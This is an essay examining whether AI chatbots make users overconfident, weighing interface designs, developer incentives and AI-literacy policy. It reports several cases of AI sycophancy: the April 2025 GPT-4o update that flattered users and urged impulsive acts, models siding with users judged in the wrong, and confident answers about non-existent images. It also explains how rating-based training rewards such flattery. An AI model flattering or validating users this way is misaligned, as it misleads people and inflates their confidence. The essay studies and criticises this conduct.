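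Paul, with his one-in-five chance, would be near the bottom of that scale and would probably still accept the Fiat. Writing down "20%" first might still help him, because if he later felt 90% sure, he could see that the other 70 points had come from the chatbot.

### Earning access to the chatbot

In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) adapted cognitive forcing to chatbots that write text. Most of the team work at Google. They had 398 people write an essay on the four-day working week, using summaries of four sources. One group had an ordinary chatbot from the start, and another had no AI.

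A third group began with a chatbot that guided them instead of writing for them. A separate program read their drafts, and the ordinary chatbot became available once a draft stated a position and at least one argument for it. The fourth group also began with the guiding chatbot, but each person's ordinary chatbot was scheduled to appear after the same wait as someone in the third group had, regardless of what the person in the fourth group had written. Afterwards, without AI help, everyone judged eight AI-written passages about the same sources. Four passages contained an error.

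| Measure | Ordinary chatbot from the start (98) | Own argument first (107) | Delay only (94) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts sent | 3.4 | 7.7 | 5.4 |
| Share of essay matching the chatbot's text | 47% | 27% | 25% |
| Minutes spent writing | 23.3 | 28.0 | 27.6 |
| Minutes spent judging passages | 22.2 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Errors found and correctly classified | 38% | 44% | 45% |

People who first had to argue used the chatbot more and copied less from it. But people who only had to wait copied just as little, so the requirement to argue may not have caused the reduction. This second group copied little partly because 34 of its 94 members submitted their essays before they received the ordinary chatbot.

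Neither design made people reliably better at judging AI-written text. Overall accuracy was between 62% and 66% in all four groups, and the differences in the last row of the table could be due to chance. People who had argued first reached the same accuracy in less time. Su and colleagues suggest that the early effort gave these people a better grasp of the sources. Another possibility is that they had set aside about an hour for a fixed fee and hurried through the second task after spending longer on the first. The delay group is some evidence against this, since it wrote for just as long but judged the passages more slowly. However, Su and colleagues recruited that group separately, so it may have differed in other ways.

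### When users resist the obstacle

Buçinca and colleagues' designs reduced usability. In Su and colleagues' experiment, people who had to argue first reported more effort than those with the ordinary chatbot (5.2 versus 4.5 on a seven-point scale), though they did not find the AI more disruptive. They could not easily avoid this step because the software blocked pasting between the essay and other windows, whereas an impatient user at home can open a different chatbot.

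The people who most need a design that slows them down may be the first to avoid it. *Drag or Traction* (2026) followed six designers who used AI to generate ideas. One copied the AI's output word for word when nothing prevented it, and rejected every attempt to slow the process down. A sample of six is too small to show how common this is, but such behavior is a serious problem for any design that users can switch off.

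The amount of friction also matters. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes earlier work on chatbots that paused or asked clarifying questions, in which users skimmed when there was too little friction and were burdened when there was too much.

### Explanations

Explanations should let users check an AI's reasoning instead of accepting its conclusion. In five studies with 731 people, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking them took less effort than solving the problem alone. Paul can't easily check the chatbot's remark that a Fiat reflects Monica's "practical and resourceful nature", because he would have to find the film. A still showing the car would let him check at a glance.

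Explanations that people can't easily check may only make them more confident. Koch describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants, in which longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect using language models in place of human readers. Explanations of an energy forecast raised the models' stated confidence but not their accuracy, and a control test suggested that the mere presence of extra text caused the increase. This is weaker evidence than the experiments with people, because models may not respond to text as people do.

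Explanations can sometimes help. Koch also cites work in which they improved people's judgment of their own ability, and of when to hand a task to the AI, by showing how human and machine reasoning differ. A paragraph that only defends the AI's answer does not show this difference.

### Evidence and source links

Showing users the evidence itself seems to work better than having an AI describe it. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants checked AI-generated answers that contained known errors. Each participant had the full source document, passages a search tool had picked from it, or a language model's explanation of whether the source supported the answer. People with the passages worked faster than those with the full document and did about as well. People with the explanation were also quick, but they relied on it too much and made more mistakes.

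Links to sources are the most familiar form of evidence in chatbots. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested them with 46 doctors working in dermatology. Each doctor answered 16 questions alone, then saw answers from CORA, a system that searches medical literature and cites what it finds. The doctors rated whether each cited source supported CORA's answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

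The table covers the cases in which CORA's advice could have corrected a doctor's mistake or caused one.

| Doctor's view of the citations | Wrong at first, switched to CORA's right answer | Right at first, gave up the answer when CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supported CORA | 93 of 121 (77%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| None supported CORA | 17 of 50 (34%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

Doctors who thought a citation supported CORA usually changed their answer, whether CORA was right or wrong. These changes helped overall, correcting 93 errors and causing 15. CORA was also right on 92.9% of the questions for which most raters found a supporting citation, compared with 65.8% of the others. But doctors still risk accepting a wrong answer when a source seems to support it.

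These figures don't prove that the citations changed the doctors' minds. Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive citations at random, and a doctor who already found CORA's answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously. The experiment also had no group that saw CORA's answers without citations, so the rise in accuracy measures the benefit of the whole system. The doctors also had to look at the sources in order to rate them, whereas ordinary users can ignore the links, as Villavicencio and colleagues' participants often did.

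### Second opinions

A second opinion gives users a reason to doubt the first, even if they don't know the subject. In *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024), people judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative, with help from an AI that judged 15 of them correctly. In the first experiment, which had 428 participants, some also saw another person's judgment of each review.

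The second opinion reduced both over-reliance and the use of good advice, but did not reliably change accuracy. When the second adviser agreed with the AI about three-quarters of the time, over-reliance fell by 0.26 standard deviations and under-reliance rose by 0.14. The improvement per review was larger than the harm, but the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so the harm had more chances to occur. A second experiment, with 516 people, produced similar results whether the second opinion supposedly came from a person or another AI.

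Letting people ask for a second opinion worked better, but only when the second adviser mostly agreed with the AI. In that case, in the third experiment, with 336 people, those who requested at least one opinion over-relied less than comparable people without the option, and did not under-rely more. People who ask for another opinion may also be more careful to begin with, and those who feel sure of a wrong answer have no reason to ask.

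A second chatbot could have helped Paul. The four models that Marcoccia and colleagues tried gave four different answers about Monica's vehicle, so if he had seen them side by side, he would have known that at least three were wrong. But models can also make the same mistake, and then a second opinion would make him more confident in the wrong answer.

### Lower acceptance, lower confidence, or neither

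In Lu and colleagues' first experiment, people who saw second opinions became more confident in the decisions they got right, rather than less confident across the board. This may help people notice which decisions need checking, but it does not lower confidence that is too high on average.

People accepted wrong advice less often when given second opinions, whereas the uncertainty percentages in Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment reduced only confidence. A product might need both, and combining them could have effects that neither has alone.

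There is only indirect evidence on how answering a question before seeing the AI's answer affects users' confidence. It may reduce confidence when the AI disagrees, as happened in Soleimanof and Neufeld's money-sharing game. When the AI agrees, users may take the agreement as confirmation, even if both have made the same common mistake.

### Tutoring modes

The main chatbots now offer modes for students that hold back the answer. Google's *AI and learning* describes Gemini's mode, Guided Learning, as a path people can choose that "helps them unearth the answer instead of just giving it away". According to Engadget's *Gemini's new Guided Learning mode can quiz students*, it breaks problems into steps, asks follow-up questions and tests what the user knows, and ChatGPT and Claude have similar features. OpenAI's version, Study Mode, gives hints and asks questions, as *Towards AI Agents for Course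 Instruction in Higher Education* (2025) explains.

These modes are a response to evidence that students can do well with a chatbot and learn little. *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (Walker and Vorvoreanu, Microsoft, 2025) reviews a study by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students completed more maths exercises with AI but later scored 17% lower on a test than students who had never had it. The harm was greatest for the weakest students. Su and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that a carefully designed tutor can reduce this harm. In another study in the Microsoft review, students learning to program with a language model rated their skills higher than their graded work justified.

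An ordinary chatbot does not always have this effect. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports a trial in which medical students in China spent a week reviewing orthopaedics with either ChatGPT-4 or conventional internet resources. The ChatGPT group scored 0.40 standard deviations higher on an exam taken without AI. Unlike someone who only wants to finish an exercise, these students had a reason to remember what they read because they were studying for an exam.

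Little independent evidence exists on the commercial modes themselves. *Towards AI Agents for Course Instruction in Higher Education* noted in October 2025 that nobody had systematically evaluated Study Mode or Guided Learning in live classrooms. Su and colleagues' experiment comes closer, because its guiding chatbot was Gemini instructed to use its Guided Learning style. But the developer's researchers ran the experiment, nearly all participants were graduates, and every version combined the tutoring style with a delay or a writing requirement.

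That experiment does suggest that the starting mode matters. After the ordinary chatbot became available, the screen stayed in tutoring mode until the user changed it. Of the 98 people in the argue-first group who unlocked the ordinary chatbot, only 46 sent it a prompt. In Gemini, by contrast, users have to turn Guided Learning on, according to Engadget, so students who just want to finish their homework can leave it off.

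Tutoring also does little for a question like Paul's. A tutor can use questions to lead a student through an equation because each step follows from the last, but Paul can't work out the make of Monica's car that way. If the tutor's answer was a Fiat, its questions might even lead Paul to infer this from her character, and he could end up more confident than if it had simply told him.

### AI summaries as the default in search

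Search engines have done the opposite by showing an AI answer before the user asks for one, as Google does with the AI Overviews above its list of links. Without an overview, someone searching for Monica's car would have had to open pages and might have found nothing, a useful sign that the answer is hard to find. Someone who sees a summary may never open those pages. According to PBS, a Common Sense Media survey found that three-quarters of American children aged 9 to 17 use such summaries.

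It is unclear whether unrequested answers do as much harm as requested ones. In Colombatto and colleagues' first study, confidence was a poorer guide to accuracy among people who had asked for AI advice. In their second study, people who received advice without choosing it showed no such change. Colombatto and colleagues infer that the harm comes from deciding to rely on advice. But people who ask for advice may differ from those who don't, and in Marcoccia and colleagues' Study 4, an unrequested answer nearly eliminated "I don't know" responses.

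In July 2026, Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, gave AI Overviews and AI Mode, the chatbot built into Google Search, its lowest rating for use by children (*Google Search*, 2026). The nonprofit discloses that the institute behind the report takes money from industry, including makers of products it evaluates. Axios' *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests* (2026) reports that the reviewers ran more than 2,600 searches from accounts set up for 11- and 15-year-olds and checked over 2,100 cited sources. AI Mode completed every homework assignment they gave it.

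Part of Common Sense Media's criticism was that AI answers appear in Search by default and that schools and parents cannot turn them off, although they can turn off the Gemini chatbot. *Scathing Analysis Concludes Google Search’s AI Tools Are Bad for Kids* (Klein, 2026) notes that users can filter the summaries out. But this leaves the choice to students, who may well prefer the quick answer.

Google rejected the findings in a statement quoted in *Google fires back at report claiming Search's AI tools are unsafe* (McNeal, 2026), calling the test queries "ambiguous and contrived" and saying that parents can turn Search off. The objection to the queries may be fair when applied to the error rates, since difficult searches would exaggerate how often the summaries are wrong, just as trick questions exaggerate overconfidence. It is a weaker objection to the homework finding, because students ordinarily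 type homework into a search box. The review tested Google's answers but did not measure how sure children became after reading them.

Google then changed the default for schools, but tied Search to AI. Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google To Turn Off Google Search For K-12 Schools* that Google announced in November 2026 that Search and Gemini would be "entirely off" for school pupils' accounts until administrators turn them on. The change takes effect in 2027, and schools that refuse the AI tools will lose Search as well, as McNeal (2026) reports in *Google is making it harder for schools to say no to AI*. Google also brought Guided Learning to Search in the same announcement. Google says Search and AI can't be separated, according to TechRadar's *‘Search and AI are deeply integrated’*.

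Merod (2026), in *How are schools responding to Google's AI Search controversy?*, reports that the Los Angeles school district, the second largest in the United States, has used another company's app to block the AI summaries in Google's search results since it restricted AI in September. Under Google's plan, schools that want pupils to see links without an AI answer above them will need such an app or a different search engine.

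## Whether developers have reason to reduce users' overconfidence

Google changed the default for school accounts after public criticism. If developers improve their products only under that kind of pressure, the argument for education seems right in its second premise, that nobody can count on developers to make products that express uncertainty.

The usual reasoning behind this premise starts with a user like Paul. If one version of a chatbot names a Fiat and another tells him it doesn't know, he will probably rate the first higher. Training the next model on such ratings teaches it to sound sure, and leaderboards also reward guessing. Paul then comes back more often, which brings in subscription or advertising money. A developer whose chatbot hesitated more would lose him to a rival. Researchers have measured some of these links, but others are only inferences.

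### From ratings to a more assured model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that in reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals can reflect whether a response is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it. A wrong answer that users like can therefore become more likely if the signal for correctness is too weak or misses the error.

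There is direct evidence that ratings reward agreement. Sharma and colleagues, cited in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), found that human preference data can favour responses that agree with the user even when they are no more truthful. But Paul had no opinion about Monica's car for a chatbot to agree with, and there is less evidence that ratings also reward confident guesses.

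Most of the models that Michael and colleagues tested were underconfident on the easier question sets, which would not happen if training on ratings simply made models surer of everything. They suggest a simpler explanation for overconfidence on hard questions, drawn from research on people. If confidence follows accuracy only loosely, it will fall less than accuracy does as questions get harder, which would produce overconfidence without any commercial pressure. However, they measured confidence by asking the models for percentages, and a model that gives a modest percentage when asked may still write in an assured tone in its ordinary answers.

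Kalai and colleagues showed that right-or-wrong scoring never rewards "I don't know", so the link from leaderboards to overconfident AI answers follows partly from arithmetic. Any claim about how much these scores affect which model a company releases is an inference.

### What users prefer, and how sure they become

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on users' preferences for replies about personal conflicts, with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a conflict described in a Reddit post, whose writer the forum's readers had judged to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The table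 shows how much higher or lower participants' ratings were, on seven-point scales, with an approving reply than with a disapproving one.

| Experiment (participants) | "I was in the right" | Willing to make amends | Quality of the reply | Would use it again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone (804) | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled human or AI (801) | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
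| Own conflict, live chat (800) | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

People preferred the replies that made them surer of themselves, but the comparison exaggerates how much appeal an honest chatbot would lose. According to an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), one chatbot in the live chat was told to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other was told to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". A fair-minded adviser would often find some fault on both sides. Without a neutral chatbot for comparison, nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from enjoying approval and how much from disliking condemnation.

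In the first of three experiments in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025), 1,083 people talked with GPT-4o, according to *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026). Some discussed gun control with a chatbot that validated their views, one that challenged them, or one with no special instructions, while a control group talked about owning cats and dogs. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the validating chatbot raised people's certainty by about 4 percentage points and made their views about 2.7 points more extreme. The chatbot with no special instructions did not reliably make views more extreme.

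Across all three experiments (3,285 participants), people preferred the validating chatbots and chose to talk to them. They also considered these chatbots unbiased and the challenging ones highly biased. Certainty about gun control can't be scored as overconfidence because there is no answer key. The "overconfidence" in the paper's title refers partly to people rating themselves above average in traits such as intelligence, which Moore and Healy would call overplacement.

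In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, people tried to discover a rule for number sequences, a task with a right answer. Of those who used an ordinary GPT chatbot, 5.9% found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who saw random sequences that fit the rule. The ordinary chatbot had the same effect as one instructed to confirm the user's guess. So a chatbot that did little to harden political views could still keep people from discovering they were wrong about something else.

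In their third experiment, Rathje and colleagues compared chatbots that supplied facts with chatbots that only validated or disagreed. One-sided facts accounted for most of the effect on certainty, while validation accounted for people's enjoyment. A developer might therefore be able to reduce users' overconfidence and keep a chatbot enjoyable by having it present the evidence on both sides in a friendly manner. The results of Cheng and colleagues also support this, because a warm tone did not change how strongly people believed they were in the right.

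Naveed and Fain used a more recent model, GPT-5.4-mini, to measure how much approval a model loses by being accurate. They created four versions by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. One version was told to judge claims on their merits and hold its position unless the user gave it a good reason to change. Two were told to be agreeable, one mildly and one strongly, and the last had no special instructions. All four scored between 53% and 54% on a general-knowledge test, but their accuracy differed on other questions when a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer.

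| Version | Right after repeated pressure | Trust (out of 5) | Satisfaction (out of 5) | Discussions in which users' confidence fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% | 3.73 | 3.76 | 13.9% |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | 4.26 | 4.41 | 3.6% |

The last three columns come from a study in which 200 people discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. People trusted the accuracy-first version about half a point less than the ordinary one. The difference in how often confidence fell is borderline statistically significant once Naveed and Fain allow for the number of outcomes they tested. People became more confident on average, and the size of the increase did not reliably differ between the versions.

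The two agreeable versions earned no better ratings than the ordinary one, and the strongly agreeable version was right only 8.7% of the time under pressure. Judged by ratings, a developer gains nothing by making a chatbot more flattering and loses a moderate amount by making it more accurate. The loss might be smaller for a chatbot that disagreed more tactfully, since Naveed and Fain could not separate the effect of what their chatbots argued from the effect of how they put it.

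None of these experiments tested a chatbot that admits ignorance. People may resent being told they behaved badly, but Paul has no stake in the Fiat. "I don't know" might annoy him, or it might make him trust the chatbot's next answer more.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of ratings changing a commercial model is an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT used at the time. OpenAI released the update over two days, 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In response, OpenAI changed the system prompt on Sunday 27 April. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

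OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a longer account on 2 May, it said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. This was an early diagnosis, and the company did not publish a comparison with a model that lacked only the thumbs signal, so the size of that signal's effect is unknown.

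Users' approval also influenced OpenAI's decision to release the update. People seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares the results. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process. The company released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

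OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to testers' impressions and let some users volunteer to try new versions early. It also committed to blocking a launch over issues such as hallucination, deception or personality, even when A/B tests looked good. It had previously used its hallucination tests mostly to track progress. For someone in Paul's position, the commitment to block launches matters more than the ones about flattery.

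The withdrawal removed an unusually flattering version but did not end sycophancy in OpenAI's models. Cheng and colleagues examined 11 models, including a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, months before the update. On posts where Reddit readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average. In Naveed and Fain's tests, the much newer GPT-5.4-mini, without special instructions, agreed with users' stated views 72% to 80% of the time, where a neutral model would score 50%. Public criticism can thus lead a developer to reverse a conspicuous change within days, while its models still usually agree with users.

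### Frequent use and the fear of rivals

OpenAI's success depends partly on getting more people to use and pay for ChatGPT, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation carried by Khaleej Times. OpenAI says that it aims for "healthy engagement" and that it watches whether users return because returning shows they find ChatGPT useful.

According to a newspaper report quoted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition in October 2025 and wrote that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. One goal was to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The Decoder attributes the pressure to grow to OpenAI's valuation of about $500 billion, which requires extraordinary revenue growth.

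These reports are good evidence that managers wanted people to use ChatGPT more often. They don't show that admitting doubt makes people use it less, because the safer version differed from its predecessor in warmth and many other ways. The effect of the business model is also inferred, and it may differ between products. Advertising revenue rises when people visit more often. Subscribers pay the same fee however many questions they ask, and each question uses computing power that the company pays for. The company needs subscribers to renew, and those who catch the chatbot in several confident errors may cancel.

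It is also uncertain how many users would leave for a rival. Cheng and colleagues asked people whether they would use the chatbot again but did not observe whether they did, and Rathje and colleagues offered a choice between chatbots only within a short experiment. Fortune (2026) reports that some users protested when OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, partly because they found its successor, GPT-5.2, cold. But only 0.1% of ChatGPT users, about 100,000 people by Fortune's estimate, still used GPT-4o every day, so OpenAI risked little by retiring it. The protest shows that some people are strongly attached to an agreeable model, but it is weak evidence of what the average user would do.

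Some commercially useful features may have the side effect of making chatbots agree with users more. Memory, for example, makes a chatbot more convenient and gives users a reason not to switch. Penn State describes research with MIT in which 38 people used a chatbot in their daily lives for two weeks. The research found that stored details about a user could make the chatbot more likely to agree with them during long conversations. OpenAI also saw memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it generally does.

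### Reasons for developers to admit doubt

Professional customers give developers a reason to reduce users' overconfidence. A Financial Times column that The Irish Times republished in 2025 argues that AI companies know their tools will be of limited use in law and medicine as long as they sometimes give confident wrong answers. The argument is plausible, although the column offers no sales figures to support it. A law firm that files an invented precedent may face an angry judge, and a hospital may have to pay for a wrong diagnosis. Law firms and hospitals also have staff who can test a product before buying it.

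Paul, by contrast, may never learn that the Fiat was wrong. When the students in Jones and colleagues' study got no feedback, they were no less likely to follow an assistant that had kept getting answers wrong. A developer's reputation can't suffer from errors that nobody notices. Developers therefore have the least incentive to be reliable where people ask about things they don't know and are less able to check the answers, which is also where AI advice seems to inflate confidence most. Consumers may still benefit if a company sells the same underlying model to hospitals and to the public, but the company could also add cautious instructions only to its professional product.

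Some users do notice that AI advice has made them overconfident. ChatGPT told one Reddit user in Noshin and Sultana's study that their feelings about a conflict with a colleague were completely justified. The user later decided that they had been reading too much into things and that ChatGPT's advice would have made matters worse. Complaints like this can damage a company's reputation, as the GPT-4o episode did, but users can make them only after working out the truth in some other way.

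Liability has similar limits. Cheng and colleagues cite press coverage of a lawsuit against OpenAI over a teenager's suicide. The risk of such lawsuits gives companies a strong reason to prevent severe harm, but ordinary overconfidence seldom leads to a loss large enough to sue over. A claimant would also have to show that the chatbot's tone, and not their own carelessness, caused the loss. Regulators were not yet addressing the problem in March 2026, when Cheng and colleagues described sycophancy as a "currently unregulated category of harm".

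Even so, companies have published a good deal of unflattering research, including Kalai and colleagues' work, largely at OpenAI, on why models guess and Anthropic's figures on how often its models abstain. According to the Financial Times column, OpenAI found that its o3 model "gave confident answers about non-existent images 86.7 per cent of the time" in one test, and it trained GPT-5 to "fail gracefully" on tasks it can't solve. This work suggests that companies have some interest in the problem, though they also choose which tests to publish. It is better evidence that developers care about accuracy than that they will accept lower ratings to get it.

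### What follows if the incentives are weak

Wineburg and Ziv concluded from the failings of AI companies that teachers should act now. Cheng and colleagues take much the same view of the companies, but propose that regulators require audits of a model's behaviour before release, with AI-literacy programmes as a complement. They argue that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem. Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, calls sycophancy a safety issue that "needs regulation and oversight" in Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026).

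If developers have little incentive to reduce users' overconfidence, possible responses include educating users and changing the incentives. Anyone who argues for education as the main remedy has to show that it would work better or sooner than changing the incentives.

Rules can only achieve what developers are able to do. Schneier (2026), in *AI Chatbots and Trust*, calls sycophancy "a design decision by the companies" and not a property of the technology. Experts quoted by Fortune (2025) were less optimistic, saying a full solution would require substantial changes to how companies develop and train models. Naveed and Fain's results give each side some support. A system prompt of a few paragraphs alone raised accuracy under pressure by 22 percentage points. But the accuracy-first version still ended up wrong on 18% of the questions and validated users in half of its responses to personal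 and social questions.

An audit for overconfidence could ask a model thousands of unpublished questions and compare its stated confidence with its accuracy. It would also have to count right answers, because otherwise a model that declined every question would pass. Auditors would need new questions each time, because developers could train their models on the old ones. The test would miss some of what matters to Paul, since a reply can state 30% confidence and still persuade him with a remark about Monica's character. Auditors could add a smaller experiment that measures how sure people become after reading the replies.

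Independent testers can compare models without a law requiring it. Naveed and Fain, of Duke University, compared four versions of a commercial model by writing their own system prompts. If leaderboards published results like theirs beside the usual scores, developers would have a reason to compete on them. Large buyers could go further and require calibration in their contracts. A hospital, for example, might require that answers given at 90% confidence be right about 90% of the time on the kinds of cases it handles. Individual subscribers lack that bargaining power but would benefit if the supplier made the same change for everyone.

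Education could change the incentives if it changed what users want. Cheng and colleagues suggest that preferences may shift once people can see sycophancy, just as people stop trusting a friend whose praise turns out to be insincere. Users who had learned to value "I don't know" would rate it more highly, and training would then reward it. But this requires people to recognise flattery, and participants called the approving and disapproving chatbots objective about equally often. Distrusting AI didn't protect people either. In the experiment with 801 people, those who believed an AI had written the reply trusted it less than those who believed a person had, but it swayed them just as much.

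Shaw and Nave, who described cognitive surrender, are cautious about every remedy. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on "Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial"* (2026), Nave says AI tends to tell people what they want to hear because "it's good for engagement". Nave sees a role for schools but says education "is not the full story", because children spend much of their lives outside the classroom. Nave would first test policies in experiments like theirs, and would favour ones that help people who surrender to AI without hindering those who use it well. Requiring AI to show calibrated confidence might meet that standard, because people who already check their answers could ignore the display.

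The case for AI-literacy education is stronger for models that regulators and buyers can't easily influence. Seven of the 11 models that Cheng and colleagues tested have weights that anyone can download. A developer may release such a model with instructions to admit doubt, but anyone who builds a chatbot on it can replace them with instructions to agree. Companies can also offer AI-literacy courses without making their own chatbots less agreeable.

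## How AI-literacy education is delivered, by whom, and how many people it reaches

The argument for education also depends on its fourth premise, that schools and public programmes can reach enough people. Governments have been promoting AI literacy since 2025. The European Union has a law on AI literacy at work, the United States has an executive order on AI in schools, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, is preparing an international test for 15-year-olds. None of these reaches someone who left school years ago and uses chatbots only in their spare time, for example to ask about films.

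### The duty to train staff in the EU

Article 4 of the EU's AI Act originally required organisations that develop AI systems or use them at work to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026, and they now have to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows both versions. The new version adds that employers need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level.

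The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the lawmakers' reasons: strict obligations would not suit every kind of company, and they added to compliance costs, particularly for smaller firms. In return, the European Commission and national governments must now help employers, and the Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply.

The law firm briefing *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (A&O Shearman, 2026) describes the new duty as an obligation of means rather than a purely voluntary one, so employers still have to do something. The old wording was fairly soft, but it named a result, which gave employers a reason to check whether their staff had learned anything. An employer can now probably comply by running a course that has no effect.

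Neither version mentions calibration. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to use AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. Employers could treat overconfidence as one of those risks, but they don't have to. *AI Literacy*, guidance from Germany's Federal Network Agency, suggests that courses start with the basics and history of AI, then cover the systems the organisation uses, and end with training for each person's role. Staff could complete such a course without being asked how confident they are in an answer.

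The agency prescribes no format or certificate, but recommends that employers evaluate their training regularly. It also warns that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, especially if someone is harmed. That gives a hospital some reason to test whether its doctors catch an AI's mistakes, while a firm that uses a chatbot to draft newsletters may only record who attended the training. The European think tank interface argues that employers need to match training to how their staff use AI, how much responsibility they carry and what the consequences could be. This fits the evidence on short warnings, which seem to work better when they name the specific threat.

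The duty covers an organisation's staff and others who work with AI on its behalf, such as contractors. OpenAI therefore has to support the AI literacy of people who operate ChatGPT on OpenAI's behalf, but not of people who use ChatGPT at home.

### A framework for schools

In June 2026, the European Commission and the OECD presented a framework for teaching AI literacy in primary and secondary schools. The Commission's *New AI Literacy Framework helps schools prepare learners* describes it as a common reference. The framework is not a curriculum, and teachers decide which parts to emphasise.

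The OECD and European Union's framework, *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (2026), covers much more than how to use AI tools. One of its competences is deciding whether to accept, revise or reject an AI's output, and the framework suggests a classroom activity for each of three levels. Beginners compare an AI's solution to a maths problem with the method their teacher taught them. At the next level, pupils check an AI's restaurant tips for their home town against other sources. Advanced pupils use trusted sources to check several AI-written interpretations of a historical event, then argue for the one they would include in a report.

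These activities give pupils practice with real answers, which is better than only telling them that AI makes mistakes. But pupils don't state how sure they are in any of the three. Another activity comes closer, with pupils brainstorming alone, looking at an AI's ideas and then discussing how seeing them may affect "originality, confidence or decision making". The discussion still doesn't show pupils whether their own confidence was justified. Teachers could have pupils rate their confidence before and after seeing the AI's solution to the maths problem, and then give them the right answer, which would add only a few minutes to the lesson.

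*Lernende für das KI-Zeitalter befähigen* (2026), the German edition of the OECD and European Union's AI-literacy framework, warns of "metacognitive laziness", in which pupils hand their thinking over to AI and become worse at regulating their own learning. It also says parents and teachers should correct the belief that AI knows everything.

### What PISA 2029 will measure

PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, will assess media and AI literacy in 2029. ACER, the Australian research organisation that will run PISA that year, expects more than 90 countries and economies to take part. Education ministries pay attention to PISA results, so schools may add what it measures to their lessons, although the test itself does not teach AI literacy.

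*Navigating an Evolving Digital World* (Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues, 2026) sets out a first draft of the assessment. Students might have to choose situations in which they would use a chatbot, or work out which images an AI generated. The experts who advised on the draft recommend spending a quarter of the time on analysing and evaluating content and another quarter on creating it.

In the longest example, students play journalists who have to check a news story before their paper publishes it. They search a simulated internet, report whether the story is accurate, partially accurate or inaccurate, and name their sources. Afterwards they learn that they should be certain of their answer because the paper's reputation depends on it, and they can ask for more time. The example has no option for "I can't tell", though that would sometimes be the right answer when a search turns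 up nothing.

The draft also suggests having students separate accurate from erroneous AI-written text. With enough examples of each, the OECD could calculate how well students in each country tell right AI answers from wrong ones (d′). It could not calculate their overconfidence, because the draft's questionnaire scales cover such things as attitudes towards AI, open-mindedness and dependence on digital devices, but not how sure students are of the answers they have just given. A confidence rating after some of the answers would provide this measure, and the OECD could still add one, since it plans to revise the draft.

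### The American executive order

President Trump signed an executive order on AI education for young Americans on 23 April 2025. It set up a White House task force and a national AI competition for students and teachers. It also directed the Education Department to prioritize AI in teacher-training grants and the Labor Department to promote AI apprenticeships. The task force was to work with AI companies, universities and nonprofits on online lessons in "foundational AI literacy and critical thinking skills". Much of the order concerns preparing a workforce that can use and build AI. It does not require teaching people to judge their own certainty, though lessons in critical thinking could include that.

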